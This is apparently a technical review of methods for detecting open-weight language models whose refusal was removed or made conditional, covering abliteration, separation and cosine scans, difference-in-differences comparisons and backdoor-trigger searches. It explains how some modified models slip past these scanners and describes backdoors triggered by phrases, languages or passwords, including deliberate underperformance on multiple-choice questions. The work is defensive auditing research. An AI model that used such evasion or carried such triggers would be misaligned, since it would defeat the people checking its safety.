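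The measured separations are uncertain. Messenger resampled the 16 pairs 1,000 times and found that the 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4 standard deviations. Of the 42 intervals (14 models with three concepts each), 26 included the 3.5 limit. Much of this uncertainty comes from the small number of prompts. For a true separation *d* and *n* prompts in each group, the standard error is roughly √(2/*n* + *d*²/(4*n*)). With *d* = 4 and *n* = 16 that is 0.61, so a model in the middle of the passing range could easily score from 2.8 to 5.2. Using 64 pairs would halve the standard error.

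Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of each interval, because the highest scores tend to be too high. If a reviewer applied the 3.5 limit to that lower end, only two of the seven instruction-tuned models would pass. The abliterated Gemma and DarkIdol would get warnings, but so would the unmodified Gemma-2-9b-it.

Another problem is that a model with no safety training can pass the absolute test. The paper reports only in its appendix that the pretrained Gemma-2-9b passed on all three concepts and scored 5.29 on harmful content, more than its instruction-tuned version. This conflicts with Messenger's argument that safety training creates the separation, although the pretrained Llama models fit that argument, with scores below 0.7. The Gemma result is less surprising given Llorente-Saguer's finding that pretrained models already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

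### What each kind of modification does to the readings

Messenger sorts modifications into four classes by their effect on the separation and the direction. The comparison with a reference model gave these results:

| Candidate | Cosine with the reference | Change in separation | Messenger's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin-2.9 | 0.38 | 53% | Fails |
| Llama-3.1, abliterated | 0.55 | 41% | Fails |
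| Gemma-2, abliterated | 0.83 | About 15% | Fails |
| DarkIdol | Not published | 4% (from the separations above) | Passes |

Dolphin's developers removed refusals from its training data. Messenger classes this as training removal, a category that also includes pretrained models served without any safety training. The separation is small at every layer, so the absolute test catches Dolphin without a reference.

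Ordinary abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from the weights, reduced Llama's separation and rotated the direction that remained, so both tests flag this model. The remaining direction's cosine similarity with the original was 0.55 at the selected layer and 0.30 at another.

The developer of the abliterated Gemma used a different procedure because the usual one had not worked well on that architecture. That procedure rotated the refusal direction but left the separation almost unchanged. Messenger says the absolute test misses this model but the comparison with the reference catches it.

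However, the comparison may miss it too under the scanner's own rules, depending on which layer is selected. The method compares directions at only one layer. At layer 33, which Messenger calls the best layer for Gemma, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation fell 15%, from 4.70 to 4.01. Both figures are within the limits. Messenger counts the model as caught because the cosine was below 0.8 at most layers in a wider sweep, with a minimum of 0.70 near the middle of the network. But the appendix gives layer 22 as the selected layer, and the model might well fail the check there.

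The released tool may be more lenient than the paper, because its PyPI page, *AMS*, gives a cosine limit of 0.7 instead of 0.8. The abliterated Gemma would pass at that limit at almost every layer.

DarkIdol is an uncensored fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an unpublished training procedure. In the first version of *AMS* (2026), Messenger suggested that the "uncensored" label might be wrong, but a later behavioral test ruled this out. The paper reports the test result as both 19 of 20 prompts (95%) and 97%, probably because the higher figure counts one partial answer as half. The separation stayed between 4.01 and 5.45 at every layer in the wider sweep, so choosing another layer would not have identified the model as uncensored.

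Messenger writes that DarkIdol's refusal direction is preserved and that DarkIdol passes both tests. Readers can confirm from the published separations that it passes the absolute test and stays within the 20% limit on drift, but they can't check whether it passes the cosine limit because Messenger gives no cosine.

### How a model can comply with its separation intact

Messenger suggests that DarkIdol's training changed only the final layers, or the way the model turns its activations into words, and concludes that probing the middle layers can't detect this kind of modification. That conclusion is too broad, because the scan tested only one way of reading the activations, and other ways of reading the same activations might have shown a change.

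One likely reason is the token the scanner reads. Messenger mentions the chat template only for the behavioral test, and the paper's sample code scans a bare prompt, so the scanner probably reads the last token of the request. Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal at that token and the refusal signal at the end of the template.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* shows how much this matters. The researchers trained linear probes on eight chat models and applied them to 138 harmless fine-tunes of those models. They counted refusal as weakened if compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the fine-tunes. The last column below applies the median losses in those 84 to the 5.67 that Messenger measured for Llama. This is only a rough illustration, since the two studies used different prompts and probes.

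| Token and probe | Separation left, refusal weakened | Separation left, refusal kept | 5.67 would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of request, original probe | 103% | 101% | 5.84 |
| End of template, probe refitted on the fine-tune | 67% | 95% | 3.80 |
| End of template, original probe | 38% | 87% | 2.15 |

Only the last of these readings would fall below 3.5. Even a fine-tune that complied with 91.7% of harmful prompts kept its full separation at the end of the request. A fine-tune like DarkIdol could therefore pass because the scanner reads the wrong token, because it refits the direction, or both. Nobody has run this test on DarkIdol, and its training may have differed from that of these harmless fine-tunes.

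The same data are evidence against using any absolute limit. Among fine-tunes of the same model, those with weakened refusal always kept less separation at the end of the template than those without, but the levels differed between models. Fine-tunes of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusal kept 57% to 76%, while some fine-tunes of Gemma-3-12B kept only 42% to 50% even though their compliance had risen by no more than eight points.

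A separation score also misses a shift that harmful and harmless prompts share. Likewise, in the invented language discussed earlier, AUROC stayed high even though the model refused only 31% of harmful prompts. To catch such a shift, a reviewer has to compare the model's projections with the reference model's.

### How much rotation is normal

Llorente-Saguer found that harm directions can rotate a long way without damage, and ordinary training rotates the refusal direction too. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue. The refusal direction drifted in all three, fastest during the first pass through the data and strongly in the layers near the output.

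Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, measured how far popular derivatives had moved from their parent models. They wanted to trace a model's origin, so they averaged the refusal directions of many layers into one vector and compared it with the parent's. For seven parents, the cosines were:

| Modification | Range of cosines | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.97–0.99 | 0 of 7 |
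| Adapters (small sets of added weights) | 0.80–0.96 | 1 of 7 |
| Fine-tunes | 0.68–0.93 | 2 of 7 |
| Merges | 0.67–0.79 | 7 of 7 |

Every merge would fail a limit of 0.8. Two models that Xu and Sheng describe as jailbroken had cosines of about 0.5, well below the merges, but the abliterated Gemma's cosine was 0.83, higher than any of these. Xu and Sheng chose models by popularity, not safety, so some of these derivatives may have lost refusal too. Their averaged vector also differs from Messenger's single-layer measurement. Even so, a reviewer who applies the 0.8 limit to merges can expect many failures that have little to do with refusal.

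In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning on harmful data turned the harmfulness direction much further, by 54 degrees on average (a cosine of about 0.58), and the probability that a reply opened with a refusal fell to between 3% and 7%. The 0.8 limit would probably catch models like these. But *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also change the layer and token at which researchers find the refusal direction. If the scanner picks a different layer for each model, part of the measured rotation may come from the difference in layers.

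Hurtado (2026) ran a larger test in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, with 57 uncensored models and 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges. The absolute test caught 35% of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. The comparison with a reference caught 42% and wrongly flagged 20%. Hurtado seems to have scored only the change in separation for the reference comparison, so the figures may not show what the cosine limit would add.

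Hurtado's own measure projects both models' activations onto the reference model's direction, takes the gap between the harmful and harmless averages in each model, and divides the candidate's gap by the reference's. A ratio near 1 means the gap is intact. Hurtado set the cutoff on some model families and tested it on others, where it caught 83% of the uncensored models with 27% false alarms.

Hurtado then added a check that uses no prompts. It subtracts the candidate's weights from the reference's and measures how much of the change lies along a single direction. Ordinary abliteration scores high because it makes nearly the same narrow change throughout the model. Together, the two measures caught 90% with 11% false alarms. But the weight check can't distinguish an edit that removes refusal from one that strengthens it. Hurtado's harmless set contained no models with strengthened refusal.

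The improvement from 35% to 83% fits the results on the 138 fine-tunes, where the original probe also revealed more than a refitted one. A reviewer who has the reference model should use its direction on both models and check the rotation separately.

### Why a pass says nothing about conditional suppression

A diagram in Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) includes fine-tuned backdoors with hidden triggers among the threats to open models, but neither Google's announcement nor Messenger's paper tests such a backdoor. All the published example prompts are in English, and none of the 14 models is known to fail only in another language, in another format or after a planted phrase. Some prompt-injection pairs involve personas, but they contrast an instruction to play an unrestricted AI with one to play a tour guide, and they don't show whether the model would refuse a harmful request while playing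 either.

Hurtado's test can't fill this gap, because Hurtado counted a model as uncensored only if it complied with ordinary harmful prompts, and excluded 14 models that still refused. A model with conditional suppression could have been among those 14.

A simple model shows why an ordinary scan could miss the problem completely. Let *x* be the activation that the reference model computes for a prompt, and suppose that the candidate computes

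*x*′ = *x* − *g* *c* *r*

where *r* is the refusal direction, *c* is the amount of refusal lost, and *g* is 1 when the condition is present and 0 otherwise. If no prompt in the scan meets the condition, *g* is always 0. The averages, the separation and the direction are then exactly those of the reference model, however large *c* is. More prompts of the same kind would make the result more precise, but it would still be a pass.

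Suppose instead that one of the 16 harmful prompts meets the condition. In the earlier invented model, where readings average 12 for harmful prompts and 4 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 2, that prompt's reading falls from 12 to 4. The harmful average drops only to 11.5, but the harmful readings are more spread out, so the separation falls from 4.0 to about 3.1 and the scan gives a warning. If all 16 harmful prompts met the condition, the separation would be 0. The scan can therefore be quite sensitive to conditional suppression when its prompts include the condition.

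Measurements on a real backdoor agree with this account. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the refusal projection for the same request was consistently lower when the trigger had appeared earlier in the conversation.

Real training may also change readings on prompts that don't meet the condition, so those prompts might help reveal accidental gaps. The study of the 138 fine-tunes used a scale where the original model's harmless prompts average 0 and its harmful ones average 1. In models with weakened refusal, the median reading at the end of the template was 0.39 for harmful requests the models answered and 0.62 for those they still refused. Even the refused requests had moved a long way toward the harmless side. If a fine-tune damages refusal a little in English and a lot in Korean, an English reading at that token might show a loss before the English replies do. All of the study's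 prompts were in English, so this is a guess about Korean.

Such a change would still be hard to interpret, because a moderate change at the token that ends the template is normal after fine-tuning. The same researchers applied a probe for request length, which has nothing to do with harm. At that token, the probe lost separation in every fine-tune, keeping a median of only 72% even where refusal was intact. And if someone trains a model to keep refusing whenever the trigger is absent, ordinary harmful prompts may show no unusual change.

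The scanner accepts custom prompt pairs, so a reviewer could translate the prompts into Korean or add a request for JSON. But its limits of 3.5 and 2.0 come from plain English prompts, so the reviewer would also have to scan the reference model with the same pairs.

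## Comparing named conditions with the reference model

A scan that uses plain English prompts can miss a candidate that stops refusing only in Korean, so a reviewer also needs to measure the candidate under each condition that seems plausible. The simplest comparison, taking the difference between the candidate's and the reference model's activations on the same harmful Korean prompts, is misleading because it mixes any loss of refusal with other changes from fine-tuning. For example, a model trained on medical notes may process every prompt a little differently, harmful or not. The difference also includes the effect of any mismatch in how the reviewer formatted the prompts for the two models.

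### Four ways to subtract activations

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, studied these errors in the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model processed 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and Nakamura read the activation *h* at the last token. For each harmful prompt, the naive difference is

*h*_tuned(prompt in the chat template) − *h*_pretrained(bare prompt)

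Pretrained models usually come without a chat template, so by default a comparison with one combines the effect of training with the effect of the template's extra tokens.

Nakamura calculated three other differences. The template-controlled difference uses the same template for both models. The within-model difference compares the tuned model with and without the template, which shows the effect of the template alone. The difference-in-differences subtracts the average template-controlled difference for the harmless prompts from the template-controlled difference for each harmful prompt, which removes any change common to both kinds of prompt.

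Each method gives 200 vectors, one per harmful prompt. Nakamura summarized them with singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to account for 95% of that total. These are the approximate ranks, and the cosine similarity between the top direction and the refusal direction, averaged over layers:

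| Difference | Effective rank: Llama, Gemma, Qwen | Cosine with the refusal direction: Llama, Gemma, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 46, 34, 34 | 0.32, 0.37, 0.18 |
| Template-controlled | 12, 17, 16 | 0.34, 0.39, 0.18 |
| Within-model | 54, 60, 40 | – |
| Difference-in-differences | 41, 43, 59 | 0.77, 0.86, 0.50 |

Using mismatched templates multiplied the effective rank by 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen. Nakamura concludes that much of the difference seen in a naive comparison comes from formatting rather than safety training.

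The rank may overstate this effect. One large shift shared by every prompt lowers the effective rank, even if the rest of the variation stays the same. A pretrained model isn't trained on the template, so matching the templates could easily introduce such a shift. When Nakamura subtracted the average from the template-controlled differences, their effective rank rose to between 76 and 80. Nakamura doesn't report the same figure for the naive differences, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from removing formatting effects.

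Matching the templates did not recover the refusal direction. The cosine stayed between 0.18 and 0.39, and only difference-in-differences raised it, to between 0.50 and 0.86. Part of this rise follows from the arithmetic. Averaged over the harmful prompts, the difference-in-differences is

(tuned harmful − pretrained harmful) − (tuned harmless − pretrained harmless)

which is the same as

(tuned harmful − tuned harmless) − (pretrained harmful − pretrained harmless)

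The first bracket of the second line is Nakamura's refusal direction, calculated on the same prompts. If the pretrained model hardly separated harmful from harmless prompts, the two directions would match almost perfectly regardless of what training did. The high cosine similarities are therefore weak evidence that the method isolates refusal.

Nakamura also used the template-controlled differences to test whether removing directions changes the models' behavior. Removing the top three directions lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 97% to 80% in Llama, from 99% to 0% in Gemma and from 96% to 54% in Qwen. Removing three random directions had little effect. In Gemma, removing the top direction alone was enough, despite its low average cosine with the refusal direction. In Llama, removing only the second-largest direction didn't reduce refusal at all. The size of a change in activations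 is thus a poor predictor of its effect on refusal.

These comparisons are all between a pretrained model and a chat model. A reviewer compares two chat models, whose activations probably differ less, so these effects may be quite different in size. The reason for subtracting the change on harmless prompts still applies.

### Using one template for both models

The chat template matters because reviewers measure refusal from the activations at its tokens. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) looked for features that a chat model has and its pretrained version lacks, and found that 40% of them are active mainly on template tokens.

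Closely related models can have different templates. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) compared four sizes of one model with reasoning turned off. In the two larger sizes, the template added an empty reasoning block before the reply, so the opening of the model's turn was 14 tokens long instead of 10. The researchers used each size's own template both before and after training. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) dealt with a similar mismatch between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B by applying the instruction-tuned version's template to both.

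A borrowed template can cause problems too, because the model may never have seen it in training. When testing the candidate's own template, the reviewer should also run the reference model with it. The candidate's refusal projection may fall only with that template. If the reference model's projection falls similarly, the template weakens refusal by itself. If the reference model's projection does not fall, the candidate has probably learned to behave differently under the template, though the reference model's unfamiliarity with it leaves some doubt.

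### Adding the condition

Difference-in-differences shows whether a candidate has lost refusal signal, but not whether the loss is specific to Korean. To check this, the reviewer can compare the change in Korean with the change in plain English. The calculation below illustrates this comparison, but it is not a validated test and its error rates are unknown.

Let *G* be the gap between the average refusal projections of harmful and harmless prompts, for one model under one condition *k*. The change in the gap is

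*D*(*k*) = *G*_candidate(*k*) − *G*_reference(*k*)

and the part specific to the condition is

*T*(*k*) = *D*(*k*) − *D*(plain English)

The table applies this to three invented candidates. Each gap is the harmful average minus the harmless average:

| Model | Gap in English | Gap in Korean | *D*(English) | *D*(Korean) | *T*(Korean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 12 − 4 = 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 | – | – | – |
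| Candidate with an inherited language gap | 12 − 4 = 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate with a general weakening | 10 − 4 = 6 | 8 − 4 = 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Candidate with a conditional loss | 11 − 4 = 7 | 6 − 4 = 2 | −1 | −4 | −3 |

The candidate with an inherited gap looks weak in Korean when viewed alone, but the reference model is equally weak there, so *D* is 0. General weakening lowers both gaps by 2, so *T* is 0. Only the conditional loss gives a *T* well below 0. Normal variation between languages or formats also cancels, as long as the reviewer has measured the reference model under the same condition.

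Korean users can be less safe than before even when *T* is 0. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that a model refuses when the projection is above 8 and that projections have a standard deviation of 2. The general weakening then lowers refusal of harmful prompts from 98% to 84% in English, but from 84% to 50% in Korean. *T* would probably also have been close to 0 in the Tiny Aya fine-tune, where the shift was about equal in both languages. The reviewer should therefore report *D* for every condition and use *T* only to judge whether a loss is specific to one of them.

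Similarly, *D* does not detect shifts that harmful and harmless prompts share. If the candidate's English averages fell from 12 and 4 to 9 and 1, the gap would still be 8 and *D* would be 0, but the model would refuse only 69% of harmful prompts. The four averages used to calculate each *D* therefore also belong in the report.

### When the subtraction goes wrong

Economists use the same calculation, which they call a triple difference, to estimate the effects of policies. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (2025) explains that in the simplest setting it is one difference-in-differences minus another, but this subtraction can be badly biased when the groups differ in ways that researchers have to adjust for. This is another reason for a reviewer to use translations of the same requests in every condition. If the English prompts are mostly about fraud and the Korean ones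 mostly about weapons, *T* could reflect the topic instead of the language.

The calculation also assumes that any bias affects both comparisons equally, as *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) points out. Here, that means fine-tuning without a conditional loss would have changed the gap by the same amount in Korean as in English. That is doubtful for a candidate trained mainly on Korean text by its developer. Such a model may interpret clumsy translations better than the reference model does, which could move its projections on translated prompts without changing how often it refuses. Measuring *T* on other fine-tunes of the same reference model, trained on similar Korean data and known to refuse reliably, would show how large it can get when refusal is intact.

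Another problem is that a triple difference is biased when the groups' outcomes are on different scales (*Non-linear Triple Changes Estimator for Targeted Policies*, 2024). In the invented example, the reference model's gap is 8 in English and 6 in Korean. If fine-tuning shrinks every gap by a quarter, the gaps become 6 and 4.5. *D* is then −2 in English and −1.5 in Korean, so *T* is +0.5, which makes Korean look less affected, even though both gaps shrank by the same proportion.

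The reviewer can avoid this by dividing the candidate's gap by the reference model's in each condition, as Hurtado did for ordinary prompts, and then dividing the Korean ratio by the English one. A uniform loss of a quarter gives 0.75 / 0.75 = 1. The candidate with a conditional loss gives 0.33 / 0.875, or about 0.38, so both the ratio and the subtraction show the loss. The two methods give different results for the general weakening, where *T* is 0 but the ratio is 0.89. Nobody knows in advance whether fine-tuning will subtract a fixed amount or shrink gaps in proportion, so a finding is more convincing if both calculations show it. Ratios become unreliable where the reference model's own gap is close to 0, as it may be in languages where it rarely refuses.

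### Whose refusal direction to use

To calculate a gap, the reviewer needs a direction to project on. It can come from the reference model or from the candidate itself.

The reviewer can measure both models along the reference model's refusal direction, and can check beforehand that this direction controls refusal. Fine-tuning experiments suggest that the original direction continues to matter. Du and colleagues added a training penalty that kept each example's projection onto the original refusal direction close to its starting value, and the resulting models were safer than those trained without the penalty. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to update the refusal direction repeatedly during fine-tuning. The new directions were unstable and often didn't reliably switch refusal on and off, so the researchers kept one direction they had calculated beforehand.

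Projecting the candidate's activations onto the reference model's direction can cause a false alarm if fine-tuning has rotated the candidate's direction. Llorente-Saguer found such a rotation in Gemma-3's harm direction. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the tuned model's own direction detected 75.1% of harmful ones, while the pretrained model's direction detected only 17.5%.

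The candidate's own direction has the opposite weakness. A difference in means points along the line on which the two averages lie furthest apart, so on the prompts used to fit it, the candidate's own direction always shows a gap at least as large as the reference direction does. If refusal is gone but the model's activations still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, the refitted direction will tend to follow that harm signal and can make the candidate look intact. Fitting a separate direction in Korean makes this worse, because it picks up whatever signal remains in that language.

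Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, provide data on both choices. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another. In some runs, they mixed in 500 safety examples, in which the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. They calculated each model's difference in means between 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts and measured refusal on 60 other harmful prompts.

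The length of a difference in means is the gap along the model's own direction, and multiplying it by the cosine with the reference direction gives the gap along that direction. Applying this to their published averages gives approximately:

| Model | Cosine with the reference direction | Gap left, own direction | Gap left, reference direction | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
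| Mistral, tasks only | 0.74 | 72% | 53% | 15% |
| Mistral, with safety examples | 0.72 | 84% | 61% | 99% |
| Llama, original | 1 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.89 | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| Llama, with safety examples | 0.83 | 91% | 75% | 100% |

In the two Mistral fine-tunes, the direction had rotated almost equally far and the gaps along the reference direction were similar, yet one model refused 15% of harmful prompts and the other 99%. In Llama, the fine-tune that refused everything kept slightly less of the gap than the one that refused 64%. The gaps along each model's own direction rank the fine-tunes correctly, but the differences are small, especially in Llama.

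One possible reason is that the models trained on safety examples also refused more harmless prompts. The harmless prompts used for the difference in means came from XSTest, whose questions sound dangerous. Mistral's refusal rate on XSTest had risen from 4.8% to 28.0%. If the projections of these prompts rose, the gap would shrink even though the model still refused harmful requests. Checking the harmful and harmless averages separately would show whether this happened.

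The safety examples may also have taught the models to refuse through a different mechanism. Removing the original Llama's refusal direction eliminated 69% of its refusals. In the Llama trained with safety examples, removing a direction newly fitted to that model eliminated only 6%, although the direction still separated the harmful and harmless prompts. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that a different layer or direction might account for the remaining refusals, since they tested only one layer per model. They chose Mistral's layer because it was in the middle of the network, and removing the direction there eliminated only 42% of refusals even in the original model, so a better-chosen layer might track behavior more closely.

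The reference model's direction still seems the better main choice, with the candidate's own as a check. The reviewer should fit both on the same plain English prompts and then apply them unchanged to Korean. Sorting the prompts by what each model refuses would undermine the comparison, because a candidate that has lost refusal would contribute a different set, and that can change the direction a great deal. Joad and colleagues found that a direction based on refused harmful prompts was almost unrelated to one based on refused harmless prompts (cosine about 0.10), although small random samples of the same kinds of prompt gave nearly identical directions (average cosine 0.96).

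If the gap shrinks along the reference direction but persists along the candidate's own, the projections alone can't show whether the direction has rotated or refusal has disappeared. The reviewer can remove the candidate's own direction and check whether it refuses less often, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did, or read a sample of replies under that condition. In the low-refusal Mistral fine-tune, reading replies would have answered the question within a few prompts.

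### Measuring a known trigger

When the condition is a single word, the reviewer can compare two prompts that differ only in that word. This removes much of the noise, since each request serves as its own control. *The Model Plants the Trigger* has the clearest such measurement, on a backdoored Llama 2 7B that complies with harmful requests if a certain word appears in its own previous reply.

The researchers built 100 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same harmful request, but one word in the model's previous reply was the trigger in one conversation and an ordinary word in the other. They projected the final-layer activation at the last token onto a refusal direction. The average projection fell from 71.04 with the ordinary word to 67.89 with the trigger, and the projection was lower with the trigger in 95 of the 100 pairs.

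The study's backdoored models, from four families, refused 96% to 100% of harmful requests after ordinary conversations. Once the trigger appeared, the Llama 2 versions gave unsafe replies 94% to 99% of the time.

The drop of 3.15 is consistent, but its size is hard to interpret. It is about 4% of the original projection, while the model went from refusing nearly everything to complying with nearly everything. The researchers don't report projections for harmless requests, which would show how much of the gap between harmful and harmless requests the trigger removed. It removed more than three quarters of the gap if harmless requests averaged 67, but about 6% if they averaged 20. In the second case, the projection would be a poor measure of refusal in this model. Using the final layer adds to the doubt, because Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers when they selected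 refusal directions.

The paper also reports no results for an unmodified Llama 2 on the same pairs. Changing a word changes the meaning of the conversation, which could lower the projection in any model. The behavioral results leave little doubt that the backdoor works, but they can't show how much of the 3.15 drop it caused. If the unmodified model's projection also fell by 3, the backdoor would account for almost none of the drop.

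The calculation used for Korean can separate the two effects if the ordinary word replaces plain English as the baseline. It needs eight averages, one for each combination of model, word and request type (harmful or harmless). Suppose that, compared with the ordinary word, the trigger word lowers the candidate's projection by 3.15 on harmful requests and 0.15 on harmless ones, which shrinks the gap between them by 3. If the trigger word shrinks the reference model's gap by 1, the change specific to the candidate is −2.

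The ordinary word could also distort the result, for example by raising the candidate's projection. Repeating the comparison with several other uncommon words would show whether the candidate reacts specifically to the trigger or to any unusual word in that position.

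## Looking for a trigger that nobody has named

Comparing a trigger word with an ordinary one only works if the reviewer knows the trigger. A reviewer who suspects a planted trigger usually doesn't know it, but does know the feared result, which is that the model complies with harmful requests. The reviewer can search the candidate model for a trigger before release, using prompts that don't contain it, or monitor incoming prompts and flag any that the model processes abnormally. Monitoring can only catch prompts that contain the trigger, so it is more useful for protecting a deployed model than for deciding whether to deploy one.

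The main methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Must a prompt contain the trigger? | Needs a clean model? | Needs other known backdoors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the activation change on ordinary text | No | Yes | No |
| Train a clean model to imitate the candidate | No, but some prompts should resemble it | Yes | No |
| Extract memorized training examples | No | No | No |
| Look for features that backdoors share | Yes | Only to find the features | Yes |
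| Apply a probe built from questions about the model's own safety | Yes | No | No |
| Compare reactions to small weight changes | Yes | No, but it needs trusted prompts | No |

### Traces of fine-tuning in ordinary text

Prompts without the trigger are useful only if the training that planted the trigger in the model also left traces in its activations on other prompts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that the shift can reveal the subject.

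They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they averaged the change in the middle layer:

*δ*(*j*) = average over texts of [*h*_tuned(*j*) − *h*_original(*j*)]

To interpret this vector, they inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which words the model predicted next, which showed the words it most resembles. They also added it to the activations while the model answered everyday requests. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks" and "investments", and with the vector added, the model responded to a request for a joke with a pitch for high-growth shares.

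The study covered 33 fine-tunes of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the altered answers and could send five prompts to the models. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the fine-tunes. Without the activation results, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 prompts. In a smaller test, the method also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tune with the pretrained model instead of the chat model it came from, so a reviewer may not need the exact parent model.

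None of the 33 fine-tunes was designed to lose refusal or respond to a planted trigger. The closest were six trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which made them misaligned more generally.

A backdoor may also leave a weaker trace. Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting to what all the training examples share. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, the trace faded, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. A backdoored model has to behave normally without its trigger, so its training data usually includes many ordinary examples. Broad chat training also left little or no trace. A clear trace can therefore suggest which subjects, languages or formats to test, but finding none is weak evidence that a model is clean.

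### Training a clean model to imitate the candidate

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a clean model differently. They fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The resulting imitation picks up the general effects of the suspect's training, but not a behavior that none of those prompts set off. They then run new prompts through both models and score each prompt *x* by how far the activations disagree, summed over the layers *l*:

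*s*(*x*) = Σ_*l* [1 − cos(*h*_imitation(*x*), *h*_suspect(*x*))]

The main test used 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them everyday requests. For each group, the researchers report how many standard deviations its average score lies above the norm.

They tested models that had lost refusal, which Minder's team did not. One model complies with harmful requests only when they appear between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Prompts with this trigger scored 205 standard deviations above the norm. Harmful requests written as role-play in an archaic voice scored 6.4, although they don't set off the backdoor. A reviewer who saw these requests near the top of the list might guess that the trigger involves old-fashioned language.

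Two other models comply when a request ends with an arbitrary string. No ordinary prompt resembles such a string, so a reviewer can't use the method to find it. Plain harmful requests ranked highest, with requests about cyberattacks 5.8 and 5.4 standard deviations above the norm. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign that somebody had tampered with refusal.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the clean model, Llama 2's chat version, shares only a pretrained ancestor with the two suspects. Two chat models trained separately will handle harmful requests differently even if neither has a backdoor, and Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to tell whether a difference comes from a backdoor or from separate training. A reviewer with the true reference model would have less of this problem. But harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusal, so a high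 score on harmful requests would suggest that refusal has changed, not necessarily that the model has a trigger.

The archaic role-play result also depends on someone having thought to include such prompts. A language model that knew nothing about the backdoors wrote the prompt groups, but the researchers specified a few topics close to the triggers, and archaic role-play may have been one of them. The main results also don't give a false-alarm rate for ordinary fine-tunes, because the researchers chose every suspect for a known or suspected hidden behavior. The top 5% of 518 groups always contains about 26 groups, even in a clean model, so someone has to judge whether those groups indicate a hidden behavior.

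The method looks more promising for conditions that a reviewer can list. One suspect, a version of Gemma 2, does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the multiple-choice group scored 12.7 standard deviations above the norm. A reviewer could add groups of harmful requests in Korean or with a demand for JSON, then use the comparisons with the reference model to check any that stand out. This would work only if the matching prompts left out those conditions. If they contained many harmful Korean requests, the imitation would learn the candidate's loss of refusal in Korean and the difference would disappear.

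The scores also depend on the choice of clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models, the scores for prompts with the trigger fell from 10.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for one and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the other. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each needed its own fine-tuning run.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A more ambitious aim is to recover the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce some of its training data, looks for recurring strings, and tests each one for the unusual attention patterns and output probabilities that triggers cause. It needs no reference model and no guess about the trigger or what it does. Microsoft's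 *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents this work as a basis for checking many open-weight models.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. More importantly, these figures don't show how well the scanner would find lost refusal, because a fixed-output backdoor makes the model produce the same text every time, while a model that has lost refusal gives a different answer to each request.

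Memorization may also be weak when the trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed string. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 random outputs from a model that quotes the villain when a prompt expresses obsession with Harry Potter. Only one output, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the trigger. Their score ranked it second of the 512, between two outputs containing only numbers and arithmetic. Combining sampling with the score might therefore work better than sampling alone, although this is only one example.

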